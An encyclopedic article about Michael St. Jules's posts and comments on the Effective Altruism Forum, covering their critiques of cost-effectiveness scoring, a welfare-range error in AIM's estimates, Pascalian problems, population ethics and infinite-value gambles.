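# Michael St. Jules as a commenter and critic on the Effective Altruism Forum

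## Michael St. Jules and the forum where they argue

Michael St. Jules is a researcher in philosophy, global priorities and animal welfare who has written on the Effective Altruism Forum since at least 2019. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and the EA Forum is its main public discussion site. St. Jules publishes posts there, but makes much of their contribution in comments on other people's posts, questioning cost-effectiveness estimates, premises about the far future or counts of the animals affected.

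On their profile, St. Jules lists interests including philosophy of mind, decision theory, moral uncertainty (how to act when you don't know which moral theory is right), "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) and indirect effects on wild animals. They also say they have "done economic modelling for some animal welfare issues".

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders and charities, has published one piece of economic research that St. Jules co-wrote. *Can Black Soldier Fly Larvae (BSFL) producers displace fishmeal?* examines production costs at four of the largest producers of these insects, which are farmed for animal feed. It concludes that costs will most likely stay too high for the larvae to replace fishmeal, leaving a smaller industry that sells to high-value markets. Shah, the lead author, credits much of the research to St. Jules's time at Rethink Priorities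 and warns that the report may not match St. Jules's latest thinking. An article in the trade magazine World Aquaculture (2025) cited the report the following year, but gave the second author's name as "Jules, M.S."

Rethink Priorities' page *Michael St. Jules* also lists a report on whether brains contain many conscious subsystems, part of a project on comparing the welfare of different species. St. Jules no longer works at Rethink Priorities. Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (August 2026) described St. Jules as a staff member of Macroscopic, which helped run an essay competition on the Forum that summer.

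### The ideas in dispute

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of five lives. Dividing this by the programme's cost gives the core of a cost-effectiveness estimate. If the programme costs $20,000, it saves one life per $4,000 in expectation. Real estimates combine many such numbers, some of which are guesses.

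Expected value calculations give uncomfortable results when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes are huge. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, so it beats the programme above by a wide margin, even though it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call such cases Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A common argument for it is that the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, so slightly improving its prospects could have more expected value than almost anything we do for the present. The strength of this argument depends partly on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the greater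 its total welfare, so adding a happy life makes it better, and human extinction would prevent an enormous amount of good. On a person-affecting view, an outcome's moral importance depends on how it affects particular individuals, and there is usually no reason to create happy lives for their own sake. St. Jules is sympathetic to person-affecting views.

Moral weight is how much one individual's interests or welfare count relative to another's, often a human's. It depends partly on the welfare range, the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a time. Suppose a chicken's welfare range is a tenth of a human's and nothing else affects its moral weight. Then moving ten chickens from their worst state to their best counts as much as doing the same for one person. Because farms hold so many animals, a small change to that fraction can reverse a comparison between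 two charities.

Finally, cluelessness is the inability to say whether an action's overall expected effects are good or bad. Saving a child's life today also changes who lives and what happens over the following centuries, in ways nobody can trace. If those effects could be large enough in either direction, the benefit to the child may not settle whether the action is good overall.

### How the EA Forum works

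Discussion on the Forum starts with posts, which can run to thousands of words. *Reflections on 7 years building the EA Forum*, by a developer of the site, describes it as a place for long-form content "that anyone can post", with threaded comments underneath. Threading suits the way St. Jules argues, because two people can exchange a dozen replies about a single premise without disrupting the rest of the discussion. Users can also write "quick takes", which are shorter and less polished. *Sarah Cheng's quick takes* points out that the home page has a section for these and another for popular comments, so readers can still find a good reply under an obscure post.

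Users vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to the author's karma, a running score. Each vote counted for one point until an overhaul in late 2018. Since then, some users' votes have carried more weight than others', and users have been able to cast a "strong" vote.

The Forum's staff occasionally hold debate weeks, in which users argue over one question and vote on it. In October 2024, St. Jules proposed future topics including longtermism against neartermism, extinction risks against s-risks, and "Saving 1 horse-sized duck vs saving 100 duck-sized horses" (St Jules (2019), in *MichaelStJules's Quick takes*, a thread they have kept adding to since). Toby Tremlett mentioned similar ideas in reply, including debates in which people would need fairly detailed cost-effectiveness thinking before they could vote.

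The forum held a week on cluelessness in August 2026. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments in response to a sequence of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional entry. DiGiovanni argues that we are too unaware of our actions' possible consequences for impartial altruism to guide us. The competition drew 76 essays, and the week's posts drew more than 150 comments.

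Researchers and funders have reason to care about comments on the Forum, partly because they use the site too. Rethink Priorities posts its research there, and reports on its web page *Animal welfare* that it has advised Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, and informed decisions at Founders Pledge, Giving What We Can and others. An objection posted under that research reaches the people who made the estimate, and anyone about to rely on the estimate can read the objection alongside any reply.

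In *calebp's shortform*, calebp wrote that there are "almost no examples of criticism clearly mattering" and that criticism has driven valuable people away from the Forum. But calebp mostly had in mind criticism of projects with fewer than ten staff. The complaint applies less obviously to comments like St. Jules's, because a researcher can correct a wrong number more easily than a founder can fix having built the wrong organisation. In *EA EDA*, an analysis of a year of Forum data, JWS (2024) cautions that some influential people in the movement hardly post at all, though they may read the Forum, and that a forum tends to reward engagement more than effects on the world.

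### Karma, comments and prizes

St. Jules had 12,149 karma on 19 April 2025, under the username MichaelStJules, and 12,670 on 12 May 2026, under the name Michael St Jules. Very little of this 521-point gain came from recent posts. The newest post on the profile in May 2026 was from 7 January 2025, and the nineteen most recent posts under St. Jules's own name had gained 31 points between them, 14 of those for a piece on fishing. The rest must have come mainly from comments, quick takes and older posts.

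You can't tell from any of this how many comments St. Jules wrote. Karma adds up votes, and votes depend on how many people see something and how quickly they can understand it. The list of debate topics with the horse-sized duck got 45 points. A long comment from March 2020, in which St. Jules works through what one can infer about one variable's effect on another when the evidence runs out, got 3. Posts also tend to receive more karma than comments. JWS found that the average post of 2023 had about four and a half times as much as the average comment.

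The best dated evidence on St. Jules's commenting comes from the same analysis, in which they ranked eighth on the whole Forum by number of comments made in 2023 and outside the top ten for total karma. The comment ranking covers only one year and omits anything users had deleted before JWS collected the data in May 2024, but it fits what other users have noticed. When Mostafavi thanked St. Jules for their articles on fishing in *Keyvan Mostafavi's quick takes*, another user added that St. Jules's detailed replies in long exchanges "aren't rewarded so much karma-wise". That user said they owed much of their understanding of welfare, infinite ethics and theories of consciousness to those comments. Someone else worried that praise for well-known contributors crowds out the unsung ones, and was told that St. Jules was fairly unsung, given how much they had contributed.

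The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) used to award a monthly Forum Prize. For February 2020, it gave St. Jules second place and $500 for a post on biases in estimates of how large, neglected and solvable a problem is. Forum moderator Aaron Gertler and four users, Peter Hurford, Rob Wiblin, Larks and Khorton, chose the winning posts. Each had at least ten votes and could give a maximum of three to any one post. Gertler wrote the published reasons, which reflect only his own views. He called the post "a simple, reasonable critique" that might improve many research projects, praised its "solid math", and liked that St. Jules had improved it after reading the comments.

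Two months later, St. Jules won a $50 Comment Prize for a comment on "Pascalian problems". Gertler alone chose the five winning comments for April and gave no reasons for the choices in *EA Forum Prize* (2020), so the award shows little more than that one experienced moderator rated the comment highly.

St. Jules won a third award in 2026, this time without money. DiGiovanni, Tremlett and Will Aldred judged the comments from the cluelessness week and named St. Jules among five winners. Aldred and Tremlett wrote that St. Jules had "deepened the bracketing discussion". They split St. Jules's $100 prize among the other four winners because Macroscopic staff could not take the cash.

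### How they argue

Bracketing is a proposed way to act despite cluelessness. Impartial Partially (2026) defended one version in *Bottom-Up Bracketing* on 17 August. In this version, you ask which option is better, all things considered, for each person affected. You set aside everyone for whom the answer is indeterminate and decide based on what is better for those who remain. A donation for malaria nets can then be the better option, because it is clearly better for the child it saves, while people in the far future are set aside.

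Another user challenged this with an example in which bracketing seems to give an absurd result. Some action gets you a tasty snack, leaves broken glass that will very probably injure someone after a hundred years, and has a third effect about which you are clueless. Because the third effect also bears on the person who would be cut, bracketing sets that person aside, and the snack is enough to favor the action.

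St. Jules objected to how the example was built. They wrote that lumping every unknown harm and benefit into one item "stacks the deck in one direction", and that the verdict would look less strange if the example named some particular ways the person at risk might gain from the third effect. The other user called this a fair challenge and specified the third effect as a shift, in an unknown direction, in the chance of a dictatorship lasting thousands of years. St. Jules split that again into causal paths that raise the chance and paths that lower it, listed other good and bad things separately, and asked what principle anyone should use to group the items before deciding which to ignore.

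The user had no general answer, and granted that regrouping the effects can change which ones get ignored. They reduced the example to four effects and said their intuition had not changed. So the example remained a problem for bracketing, but it no longer supported the easy alternative of ignoring whatever you are clueless about, because that rule now needed an account of what counts as a single effect.

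St. Jules sometimes challenges a view just by asking a question. In the same run of comments, St. Jules asked whether DiGiovanni had ever taken an action that, given their present views on cluelessness, they should have preferred in advance on impartial consequentialist grounds. Breathing was the first example, and an edit added odder ones, such as not kicking a puppy when nobody would find out, or finishing off a snail you have already stepped on. DiGiovanni's apparent reply was "I think no", which they said seems like common sense once you take in how far an action's unintended effects outweigh the intended ones. The question did not change DiGiovanni's mind, but it gave readers concrete cases for judging a very abstract position.

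In an autumn 2026 comment on slaughter methods, St. Jules asked whether argon gas needs to knock animals out almost instantly, as long as it does so reliably, without distress, and before slaughter. They noted that electrical stunning can also go wrong and cause pain. Both methods seemed better to them than carbon dioxide, but they declined to choose between the two without more evidence on how each works in practice.

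St. Jules is also self-critical. Bracketing has trouble with individuals who would exist under only one of the options, and St. Jules had sketched a fix that matched each of them with a "counterpart" who would exist under the other, so that many more of them could drop out of the comparison. St. Jules began a follow-up with "Hmm, I think I made some unjustified leaps in the above comment." Some of the possible individuals under one option might clearly fare better than the average possible individual under the other, and some clearly worse, in which case they would not drop out. The verdict might also depend on whom you match first, because you have to recompute the average for everyone left each time you match and remove someone.

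The quick takes include older examples. In March 2020, while explaining their doubts about speculative causes, St Jules wrote, "Maybe I'm far too skeptical." That August they posted a "half-baked attempt" to repair a rule for choosing under deep uncertainty, which compares two options by pairing up the probability distributions for each. They later added at the top, "EDIT: I think this approach isn't very promising", and left the attempt below it.

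## Hidden errors in cost-effectiveness estimates

The post that won St. Jules a Forum Prize in February 2020 is about comparing whole problems, such as malaria or factory farming, before anyone has costed a particular programme. Effective altruists often do this with three factors. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, defined them so that they multiply together into a cost-effectiveness estimate:

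- Scale is how much good it would do to solve one per cent of the problem.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve.
- Neglectedness is the percentage that one extra dollar would add to the resources already going to the problem.

When you multiply the three, the percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. Suppose solving 1% of a disease would gain 10,000 years of healthy life, spending 1% more money would solve 0.1% of it, and the world spends $50 million a year on it. Then an extra $500,000 would gain 1,000 years of healthy life, or one year for every $500.

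Problems can differ a thousandfold or more on each factor, so 80,000 Hours scored the factors on logarithmic scales, where equal steps stand for equal multiples. Because log(a × b) = log(a) + log(b), you can add the three scores instead of multiplying the factors. Two points stand for a factor of ten, so a problem that totals 26 should offer ten times as much good per dollar as one that totals 24.

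### Averaging the scores

In *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, St. Jules (2020) accepted this arithmetic and asked what goes wrong when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a factor has a 10% chance of being 1 billion and a 90% chance of being 1 million. Its average is 100.9 million, which has a base-10 logarithm of 8.0. But someone who thinks in scores will probably average the two logarithms, 9 and 6, weighted by their probabilities, and get 6.3. That corresponds to about 2 million, which is about one-fiftieth of the correct average.

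Averaging the scores always biases the comparison against high-risk, high-reward causes. A logarithm grows more slowly as its input rises, so it shrinks rare, enormous outcomes far more than common, modest ones (the general result is Jensen's inequality). The correct method is to average first and then take the logarithm.

In this example, St. Jules labelled the two results, 14.5 and 18.4, as base-10 logarithms, but they are natural logarithms. St. Jules then converted the results to "closer to 7 vs 9" on 80,000 Hours' scale. The correct scores are 12.6 and 16.0, a gap of 3.4 points instead of about two, so the errors made the problem look smaller than it is. Nobody mentioned the errors in the comments.

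People can make the same mistake without calculating anything, for example by scoring a problem's Solvability as 4 because it seems to lie somewhere between 3 and 5. St. Jules pointed out that if every value in that range is equally likely on the ordinary, non-logarithmic scale, the score should be 4.7. (This assumes each point represents a factor of ten. If two points represent a factor of ten, the score is about 4.5.) They added that realistic guesses should probably lean towards the low end, and that people may already be too generous to risky ideas because of the "optimizer's curse", in which the option that looks best tends to be one whose value was overestimated. They therefore did not claim to know the overall direction of the bias.

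### Scores below zero, and work that does harm

A logarithm is negative for any number between zero and one, so some scores ought to be negative. St. Jules had seen negative scores only in comments on 80,000 Hours' page about the framework. St. Jules worried that people were treating zero as the lowest possible score, which could raise the scores they considered reasonable or lead them to discard a cause that does badly on one factor and very well on another.

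Their one example from an organisation's published work was a Neglectedness score from 80,000 Hours. On its scale, $100 billion of annual spending scores 0, so $300 billion should score about −1. 80,000 Hours gave health in poor countries a 2, even though it noted that the least developed countries and India spend about $300 billion a year on health. St. Jules allowed that the 2 might still be defensible if much of that money does little good.

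Negative scores become normal as you define the problem more narrowly. St. Jules offered "donate this $1 to the Against Malaria Foundation" as a mock new cause area. Its Scale is tiny, but it is extremely neglected, and it can still be a good thing to do. Thanking someone who has helped you is similar, because it takes almost no effort.

Harm causes a different problem, since zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. A project with a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of harm has an expected value of 90 − 50, or 40 units. Anyone who converts each outcome to a score before averaging can't score the harm, and if they leave it out, they will rate the project at 100. St. Jules suspected that some people weren't seriously considering net harm, because their analyses contained no undefined scores. St. Jules also saw an innocent explanation. People who average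 first would get an undefined score only for work that does more harm than good in expectation, and they would drop that work anyway.

### Factors that move together

The last error St. Jules identifies is estimating the average of a product by multiplying the averages of its factors. The two are equal only if the factors are uncorrelated.

Suppose two factors are equally likely to be 10 and 1 or 1 and 10. Their product is 10 either way, but each factor averages 5.5, and multiplying those averages gives 30.25, about three times too high. If the factors are instead equally likely to be both 10 or both 1, the product is 100 or 1 and averages 50.5, so the same estimate of 30.25 is too low.

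The gap between the two calculations is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Its size cannot exceed the product of the two factors' standard deviations. Each standard deviation here is 4.5, so the estimate can be off by at most 20.25, and both examples reach that limit (30.25 − 20.25 = 10, and 30.25 + 20.25 = 50.5). St. Jules gave this bound and several others so that people could check how much a correlation might matter without measuring it.

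The error can grow without limit as the uncertainty widens. If one factor is 1 and the other is 0.001, and you don't know which is which, the product is 0.001, but multiplying the averages gives about 0.25, which is about 250 times too high. St. Jules was somewhat reassured by cases where at most one of the three factors ranges over several orders of magnitude, because the error should then stay within a few orders of magnitude. An error that size could still change the ranking of problems whose totals differ by only a few points.

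It is harder to say how often real factors behave like this. A commenter, Flodorner, suggested that correlations between problems need not matter, and that correlated errors in people's estimates were more likely to cause trouble, for example when a good impression of a cause raises every score. Flodorner later partly withdrew the comment. St. Jules replied with cases where uncertainty about a single problem links its factors, and added them to the post. We don't know which wild animals are sentient. If many more are than we expected, the problem is larger, and making relative progress on it may be harder. But it may be cheaper to help invertebrates than vertebrates, and if so, finding out that invertebrates are sentient would raise Scale and Solvability together. How powerful advanced AI becomes probably also affects both how much is at stake and how hard it is to align. These are reasons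 to expect some correlation, but for wild animals St. Jules could not say whether it is positive or negative.

### Has anyone made a wrong decision?

Sanjay, another commenter, thought the concerns amounted to "spurious levels of accuracy or edge cases", and asked for specific examples of 80,000 Hours or another organisation making a wrong decision because of them. St. Jules pointed back to the Neglectedness score for health in poor countries and wrote, "No other examples come to mind." St. Jules was more worried about analyses that individuals write mostly on their own, with less review.

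A week later, AllAmericanBreakfast made the more basic objection that the three factors are a rough way of communicating, and that refining the mathematics gives them an unwarranted "sheen of precision". The commenter also asked how an organisation could improve its analysis. St. Jules conceded that effective altruist organisations mostly weren't making the mistakes about averaging scores, negative scores and net harm, and said those were simple to fix anyway.

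To handle correlations, they proposed giving each factor a probability distribution, using the bounds to check whether dependence between the factors could change your priorities, and modelling the dependence only if it could. They mentioned Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for uncertain quantities, but warned that its random sampling can miss very unlikely outcomes, which is a serious flaw if most of the value comes from those outcomes. Where a cost-effectiveness analysis of a specific programme exists, you can use that instead of the three factors.

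AllAmericanBreakfast also asked about an older criticism, that the framework makes assumptions about how returns change as a problem receives more money. St. Jules replied that the product of the factors is, by definition, always good done per extra resource, so if Neglectedness builds in diminishing returns, the other factors must compensate. The result can still depend on how large an increase in resources you consider.

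Sanjay's request is fair, and the post does not really meet it. One questionable score, which may not have changed any decision, is weak evidence that organisations were making mistakes. The point about correlations is stronger, because St. Jules never conceded that organisations were handling them, and nobody in the thread argued that they were.

### The missing welfare ranges

In October 2024 St. Jules found an error in an organisation's own numbers, the kind of mistake Sanjay had asked for. Ambitious Impact (AIM) researches ideas for new charities and helps people found them through its Charity Entrepreneurship programme. *Ambitious Impact's cost-effectiveness estimates suggest the best interventions in animal welfare are...* (Grilo, 2024) collected AIM's estimates for its recommended programmes and compared those for animals with those for global health. About two and a half hours after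 the post went up, St. Jules asked, "Does this account for probability of sentience and welfare ranges/moral weights?"

Grilo replied within the hour that the estimates allowed for the chance that an animal isn't sentient, but apparently not for differences in welfare range among sentient animals. Within three days, Vicky Cox, a researcher at AIM, had confirmed this. AIM had in effect given every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human. If a fish's range is a tenth of a human's, AIM's estimate of the benefit to that fish was ten times too high. The mistake also biased comparisons between species in favour of those with the smallest ranges.

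Grilo recalculated with Rethink Priorities' median welfare ranges and updated the post. Animal welfare was still more cost-effective, by a factor of 48.7 at the 5th percentile, which compares programmes near the bottom of each list. Grilo preferred this statistic as the best guide to what extra money would achieve, but it is also the most favourable to animals of the five in the post. The ratio was 18.1 at the median, 12.9 for the geometric mean, 4.64 for the ordinary mean and 2.00 at the 95th percentile.

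Joey Savoie, AIM's chief executive, thought the comparison needed a much larger discount because the animal figures were far less certain than the health ones. Savoie would shrink weaker estimates by more than a factor of ten, even when they came from the same organisation. Grilo replied that so large a cut makes sense only if you were already confident that animal programmes are much less cost-effective, and saw no good reason for that confidence. This disagreement matters more than the correction did, because a tenfold cut would leave animal welfare ahead on three of Grilo's five statistics and behind on the other two.

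In a later post, *Cost effectiveness of the fish welfare interventions*, Grilo credited St. Jules with exposing the assumption and worked out what it meant for particular charities. By then AIM had replaced the old welfare measure, but several of its recommendations dated from before the change. With the corrected ranges, a planned organisation for farmed fish in East Asia looked less than 1% as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages, and Grilo urged AIM to reconsider founding it. The estimated cost-effectiveness of a charity working on humane slaughter of fish fell to 12.3% of that of the hen campaigns.

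But Grilo also thought that AIM had greatly underestimated how much suffering humane slaughter prevents. If stunning a fish spares it as much pain as Grilo estimated for shrimp, relative to each animal's welfare range, the same charity would be 10.5 times as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. St. Jules had caught a real error, but AIM's doubtful estimate of the suffering prevented by stunning affected the result for this charity far more.

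Replying for the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity that AIM had helped to found, a staff member called the concern about welfare ranges valid but "only a small negative update", since research on them is young and the animal movement will probably have to do significant work for fish in any case. The charity also disowned the estimates of suffering that Grilo had taken from AIM's original calculations and used for its work.

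### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Even an estimate without mistakes can give a Pascalian result. Balfour (2020) retells the standard example, Pascal's mugging, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A mugger promises Pascal a reward so large that handing over his wallet maximises expected utility, although Pascal will almost certainly get nothing back. Balfour's own mugger instead exploits research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

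Gertler described St. Jules's prize-winning comment of April 2020 only as "on Pascalian problems". It is almost certainly their reply to Alex HT's post *If you value future people, why do you consider near term effects?*, since that reply opens with the same phrase. Alex HT had argued that the long-term effects of our actions dominate the immediate ones, so anyone who values future people should choose what to support by its long-term effects. Alex HT ended the post by asking what was missing from the argument.

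St. Jules suggested that the best response to Pascalian problems is a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is) with a ceiling and a floor. If saving lives could never be worth more than a million units, the one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives would be worth at most a thousandth of a unit. That is less than the one-in-ten chance of saving 50, which is worth about five units if each life is worth roughly one. With a ceiling of a trillion units, however, the long shot could again be worth more, and St. Jules did not propose a level for the ceiling.

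With a ceiling, the value of an outcome can no longer be the sum of the value of its parts, because a sum can grow without limit. St. Jules openly accepted this drawback. They would rather give up simple addition than their strong prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. They also found it hard to believe that enough headaches could add up to something worse than a death, as simple addition implies.

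One of their examples applied the arctangent, a function that climbs steeply around zero and levels off in both directions, to total welfare. When you know what each action will lead to, this ranks outcomes exactly as the plain total would. Under uncertainty, the welfare of people your choice doesn't affect can change which action ranks higher. Suppose you can add one unit of welfare for certain or take a 50% chance of adding three. If everyone else's welfare sums to zero, the arctangent favours the certain unit. If it sums to −10, the arctangent favours the gamble.

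Alex HT admitted not fully understanding the comment and being more sympathetic to adding up welfare, but said the comment helped to answer the question "and updates me a bit". A 2024 note at the top of *If you value future people, why do you consider near term effects?* disowned much of the post as overconfident or confused, but did not mention St. Jules.

St. Jules later added a correction above the original comment, saying they had perhaps confused two kinds of caution, one about how well the world goes and one about how much difference you make yourself. A ceiling makes it less compelling to turn a good future into a spectacular one. With the arctangent, going from a total of 10 to 1,000 adds only 0.10. But going from 0 to 10 adds 1.47, so if extinction counts as zero, securing a good future instead of extinction becomes more compelling than before.

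## Population ethics and the case for longtermism

On the total view, a future is worth the sum of its inhabitants' welfare, so an empty world is worth zero. If extinction would kill the 8 billion people alive today and prevent 10 quadrillion happy lives, cutting the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 present lives in expectation and add 10 billion future ones. If each of those lives, present or future, is worth $4,000, the total view justifies spending about $40 trillion to cut the risk by that much.

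Someone who sees no reason to create happy lives would stop at $32 million. That is still a lot for a one-in-a-million change, because extinction would be very bad for people who already exist. You can also reject the total view and still give extinction some further weight. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, rejects any view that requires us to create people just because they would be happy, but does not deny that there is "moral pressure to avoid extinction". Pummer objects that total utilitarianism could require enormous sacrifices from everyone alive to get 10^40 happy people in the far future instead of 10^20.

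St. Jules set out their own priorities in March 2025, during a Forum debate on whether to reduce the risk of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. In *Discussion Thread*, they wrote that they saw no value in ensuring that future individuals exist "for their own sake", and that preventing extinction would mainly benefit the billions who would otherwise die in it. If we survive, an astronomical number of individuals could have welfare at stake, so St. Jules prioritised them "on the basis of their numbers". They thus reached a longtermist conclusion without relying on the total view. Another user, Bella, favoured extinction work, mostly because she doubted how much anyone could do to improve the futures where we survive, so population ethics can't settle their disagreement.

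### Ways around the impossibility theorems

Person-affecting views violate some conditions that look obvious, but so does every other theory. Each impossibility theorem in population ethics proves that no ranking of populations can meet all of several plausible conditions. One common condition is avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The total view implies this conclusion, because a trillion people at welfare level 1 have more total welfare than a billion people at level 100.

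In a 2026 comment, St. Jules argued that the theorems leave other options. One is to accept that some outcomes are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. You can tell incomparability from equality by improving one outcome slightly. If a world with an extra happy person were exactly as good as a world without them, making that person a little happier would make their world the better one, but if the worlds are incomparable, it may not.

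Another response is to reject the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on what else is available. A diner who prefers chicken to fish, but switches to fish after learning that there is also beef, seems confused. But suppose you can have no child or a child with welfare 5, and either is permissible. If you could also give the same child welfare 8 without making anyone else worse off, having the child at 5 would become wrong, because you could have done better by that child, while having no child might still be permissible. St. Jules argued that an extra option isn't irrelevant if a theory can explain why it matters.

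St. Jules thought people usually call these exits counterintuitive, not repugnant, but had also heard person-affecting views described "in quite derisive terms". They wanted to "put empathy first" and let the structure of comparisons follow from that. They expected quite important consequences for the choice of causes if more effective altruists took the exits seriously.

Defenders of the total view reply that these alternatives have implications as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion. *Puzzles for Everyone*, an essay answering a critic of longtermism, calls population ethics a "pick your poison" situation, in which you can't refute a view just by pointing to one unwelcome implication. An example that a Forum user credited to the philosopher Teruji Thomas illustrates the problem. The numbers are welfare levels, and a dash means the person never exists.

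| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

D is A plus one happy person, so if adding happy people is neutral, D is no better than A. C and D contain the same people and the same total welfare, so we can suppose they are equally good. B and C have the same welfare levels but different people, so they seem equally good too. It follows that B is no better than A, which is hard to believe because B avoids a miserable life and contains two happy ones instead.

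You can block the argument by refusing to chain the comparisons together, which is roughly what St. Jules recommends, but then you need another way to choose when all four options are available. Appealing to incomparability also has problems. Arrhenius and Stefansson argue that a proposal by Hájek and Rabinowicz, which allows degrees of incommensurability, can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion only by giving implausible weight to inequality. The proposal then implies that a population is not always worse than another of the same size in which everyone is better off. St. Jules is right that the theorems don't force anyone to accept the total view, but their comment does not show that rejecting it has only minor drawbacks.

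### Weak actualism

St. Jules's preferred way of putting empathy first starts from weak actualism, which St. Jules summarises as the view that an option is permissible only if it is no worse than any other for the people who would exist if you chose it.

Many people find it intuitive, but hard to justify, that it is wrong to create someone whose life would be miserable, yet permissible either to create or not to create someone whose life would be happy. Philosophers call this pattern the Asymmetry. The reasoning is that a miserable person would have been better off if you hadn't created them, while a happy person has nothing to object to. In either case, if you don't create the person, nobody exists for whom your choice was worse.

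The standard objection is that any argument against creating miserable people can be turned around, since if the complaints of the miserable count, the gratitude of the happy should too. In a January 2025 post on actualism and extinction, St. Jules answered by imagining that you start in each outcome and move to whichever outcome the preferences in it favor. If you start in a world with a miserable person, you move to the world without them, and nobody there wants to move back. If you start in a world with a happy person, you stay, but you also stay if you start in the world without them, because the happy person's gratitude, though real, gives nobody there a reason to leave. A defender of the total view can still say that we should count the gratitude before deciding which world to make actual, and I don't think imagining moves between worlds answers that.

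Weak actualism sometimes forbids every available option. In a case from the philosopher Jack Spencer, you must create either Misery, whose life would be miserable, or Moremisery, whose life would be even worse. Whoever you create would have preferred that you chose the other option. St. Jules would compare how strong the two objections are and create Misery, who would object less.

Cases with three options are harder. Here is a small version of the Repugnant Conclusion:

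| Option | Ten original people | A thousand extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 each | – |
| Mixed | 101 each | 1 each |
| Huge | 3 each | 3 each |

Weak actualism rules out Small, because the ten people in it would do better in Mixed. It also rules out Mixed, because in Huge the thousand would gain 2,000 units in total and the ten would lose only 980. That leaves Huge, where the ten have lost almost everything they had in Small.

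St. Jules calls the usual rule "myopic" and proposes backward induction, which means working out where a choice would eventually lead before making it. The ten people in Small would each gain one unit by moving to Mixed, but the same reasoning would then lead them to Huge. If they look ahead, they are choosing between 100 units each in Small and 3 in Huge, so they should stay in Small. Small therefore becomes permissible, but so does Huge, because nobody in Huge would gain overall by leaving.

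The numbers and the reading here are only illustrative, because St. Jules has described the method in a sentence or two and left the details in an unpublished draft. In the January 2025 post, St. Jules wrote that most existing versions of actualism can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion, or to replacing existing people with better-off ones, when there are more than two options, and promised a new approach in another piece. The post shows no comments on St. Jules's profile, so the idea received little public scrutiny until the cluelessness week of 2026. Impartial Partially then agreed that myopia was a problem, but thought it avoidable and asked to read the draft.

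The two-option case is enough for St. Jules's argument about extinction. If humanity dies out, the happy people who would have existed won't mind never existing, so preventing extinction matters less than on the total view. Stricter views, on which happy lives can't make up for miserable ones, imply that we should welcome extinction to spare future people from bad lives, but St. Jules did not conclude this, and their arguments don't require those views. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, similarly draws on a working paper that denies that the Asymmetry supports anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. Thomas, in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, sets out several complete theories of the Asymmetry before considering what they imply about extinction risk, so the person-affecting answer depends on which version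 you hold.

### Gambles with infinite expected value

St. Jules has also used decision theory to argue against the total view, in an earlier post about gambles whose possible value has no upper limit. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^n with probability 1/2^n, so there is a half chance of 2, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible payouts adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. But every payout is finite, so judged by expected value, the gamble is better than every one of its possible results.

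This leads to trouble even without an infinite payoff. Suppose you hold such a gamble, and a genie offers to tell you how it will turn out. You accept and hear some finite number. The genie then offers to replace that outcome with a fresh gamble of the same kind for $100. The fresh gamble has infinite expected value, so you pay, whatever number you heard. But beforehand, a fresh gamble minus $100 was plainly worse than the gamble you already had. If you foresee this, you should pay the genie, say, $50 not to tell you the outcome. So you either go against your own preferences later or pay to avoid free and harmless information.

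St. Jules then cited two theorems that need no genie. They involve four principles:

- Stochastic dominance: if one gamble gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some, prefer it.
- Impartiality: only the number of people at each welfare level matters, not who they are.
- Anteriority: if two gambles give everyone the same prospects, they are equally good.
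- Separability: people whom your choice doesn't affect can't change which option is better.

Once gambles like the St Petersburg game are allowed, the first two principles are inconsistent with separability. They are also inconsistent with anteriority, given a weak further assumption, for example that adding two hellish lives to a world of equally hellish lives makes it worse. Arguments for utilitarianism rely on principles like these, so St. Jules concluded that the arguments, when naturally generalized, undermine utilitarianism. St. Jules made clear that this gives no positive reason to adopt any other view, and later added that many rivals of utilitarianism are affected too.

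One commenter objected that the part of the universe we can affect will always be finite. St. Jules replied that this isn't enough, because every result of the St Petersburg game is finite too, and that you would need a limit you were completely certain nothing could pass. The commenter answered that no particular limit is needed as long as a payoff's size times its probability shrinks towards zero. That condition is too weak, though neither of them said so. If a payoff of 2^n has a probability proportional to 1/(n × 2^n), the product shrinks like 1/n, but the expected value is still infinite. St. Jules instead pointed out that if you give any chance at all to a distribution with infinite expected value, your overall expected value is infinite as well.

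Grilo, who strongly endorses total utilitarianism, upvoted the post but made a different objection. Grilo argued that we have no evidence that one action is likelier than another to produce welfare beyond some enormous level, so the difference between two actions is bounded even if total welfare isn't. St. Jules answered that preventing extinction could make a difference of any size if we can't be certain how long our descendants might last. This seems right to me as a reply to someone who is certain the difference is bounded, but it relies on possibilities that St. Jules also considered very unlikely.

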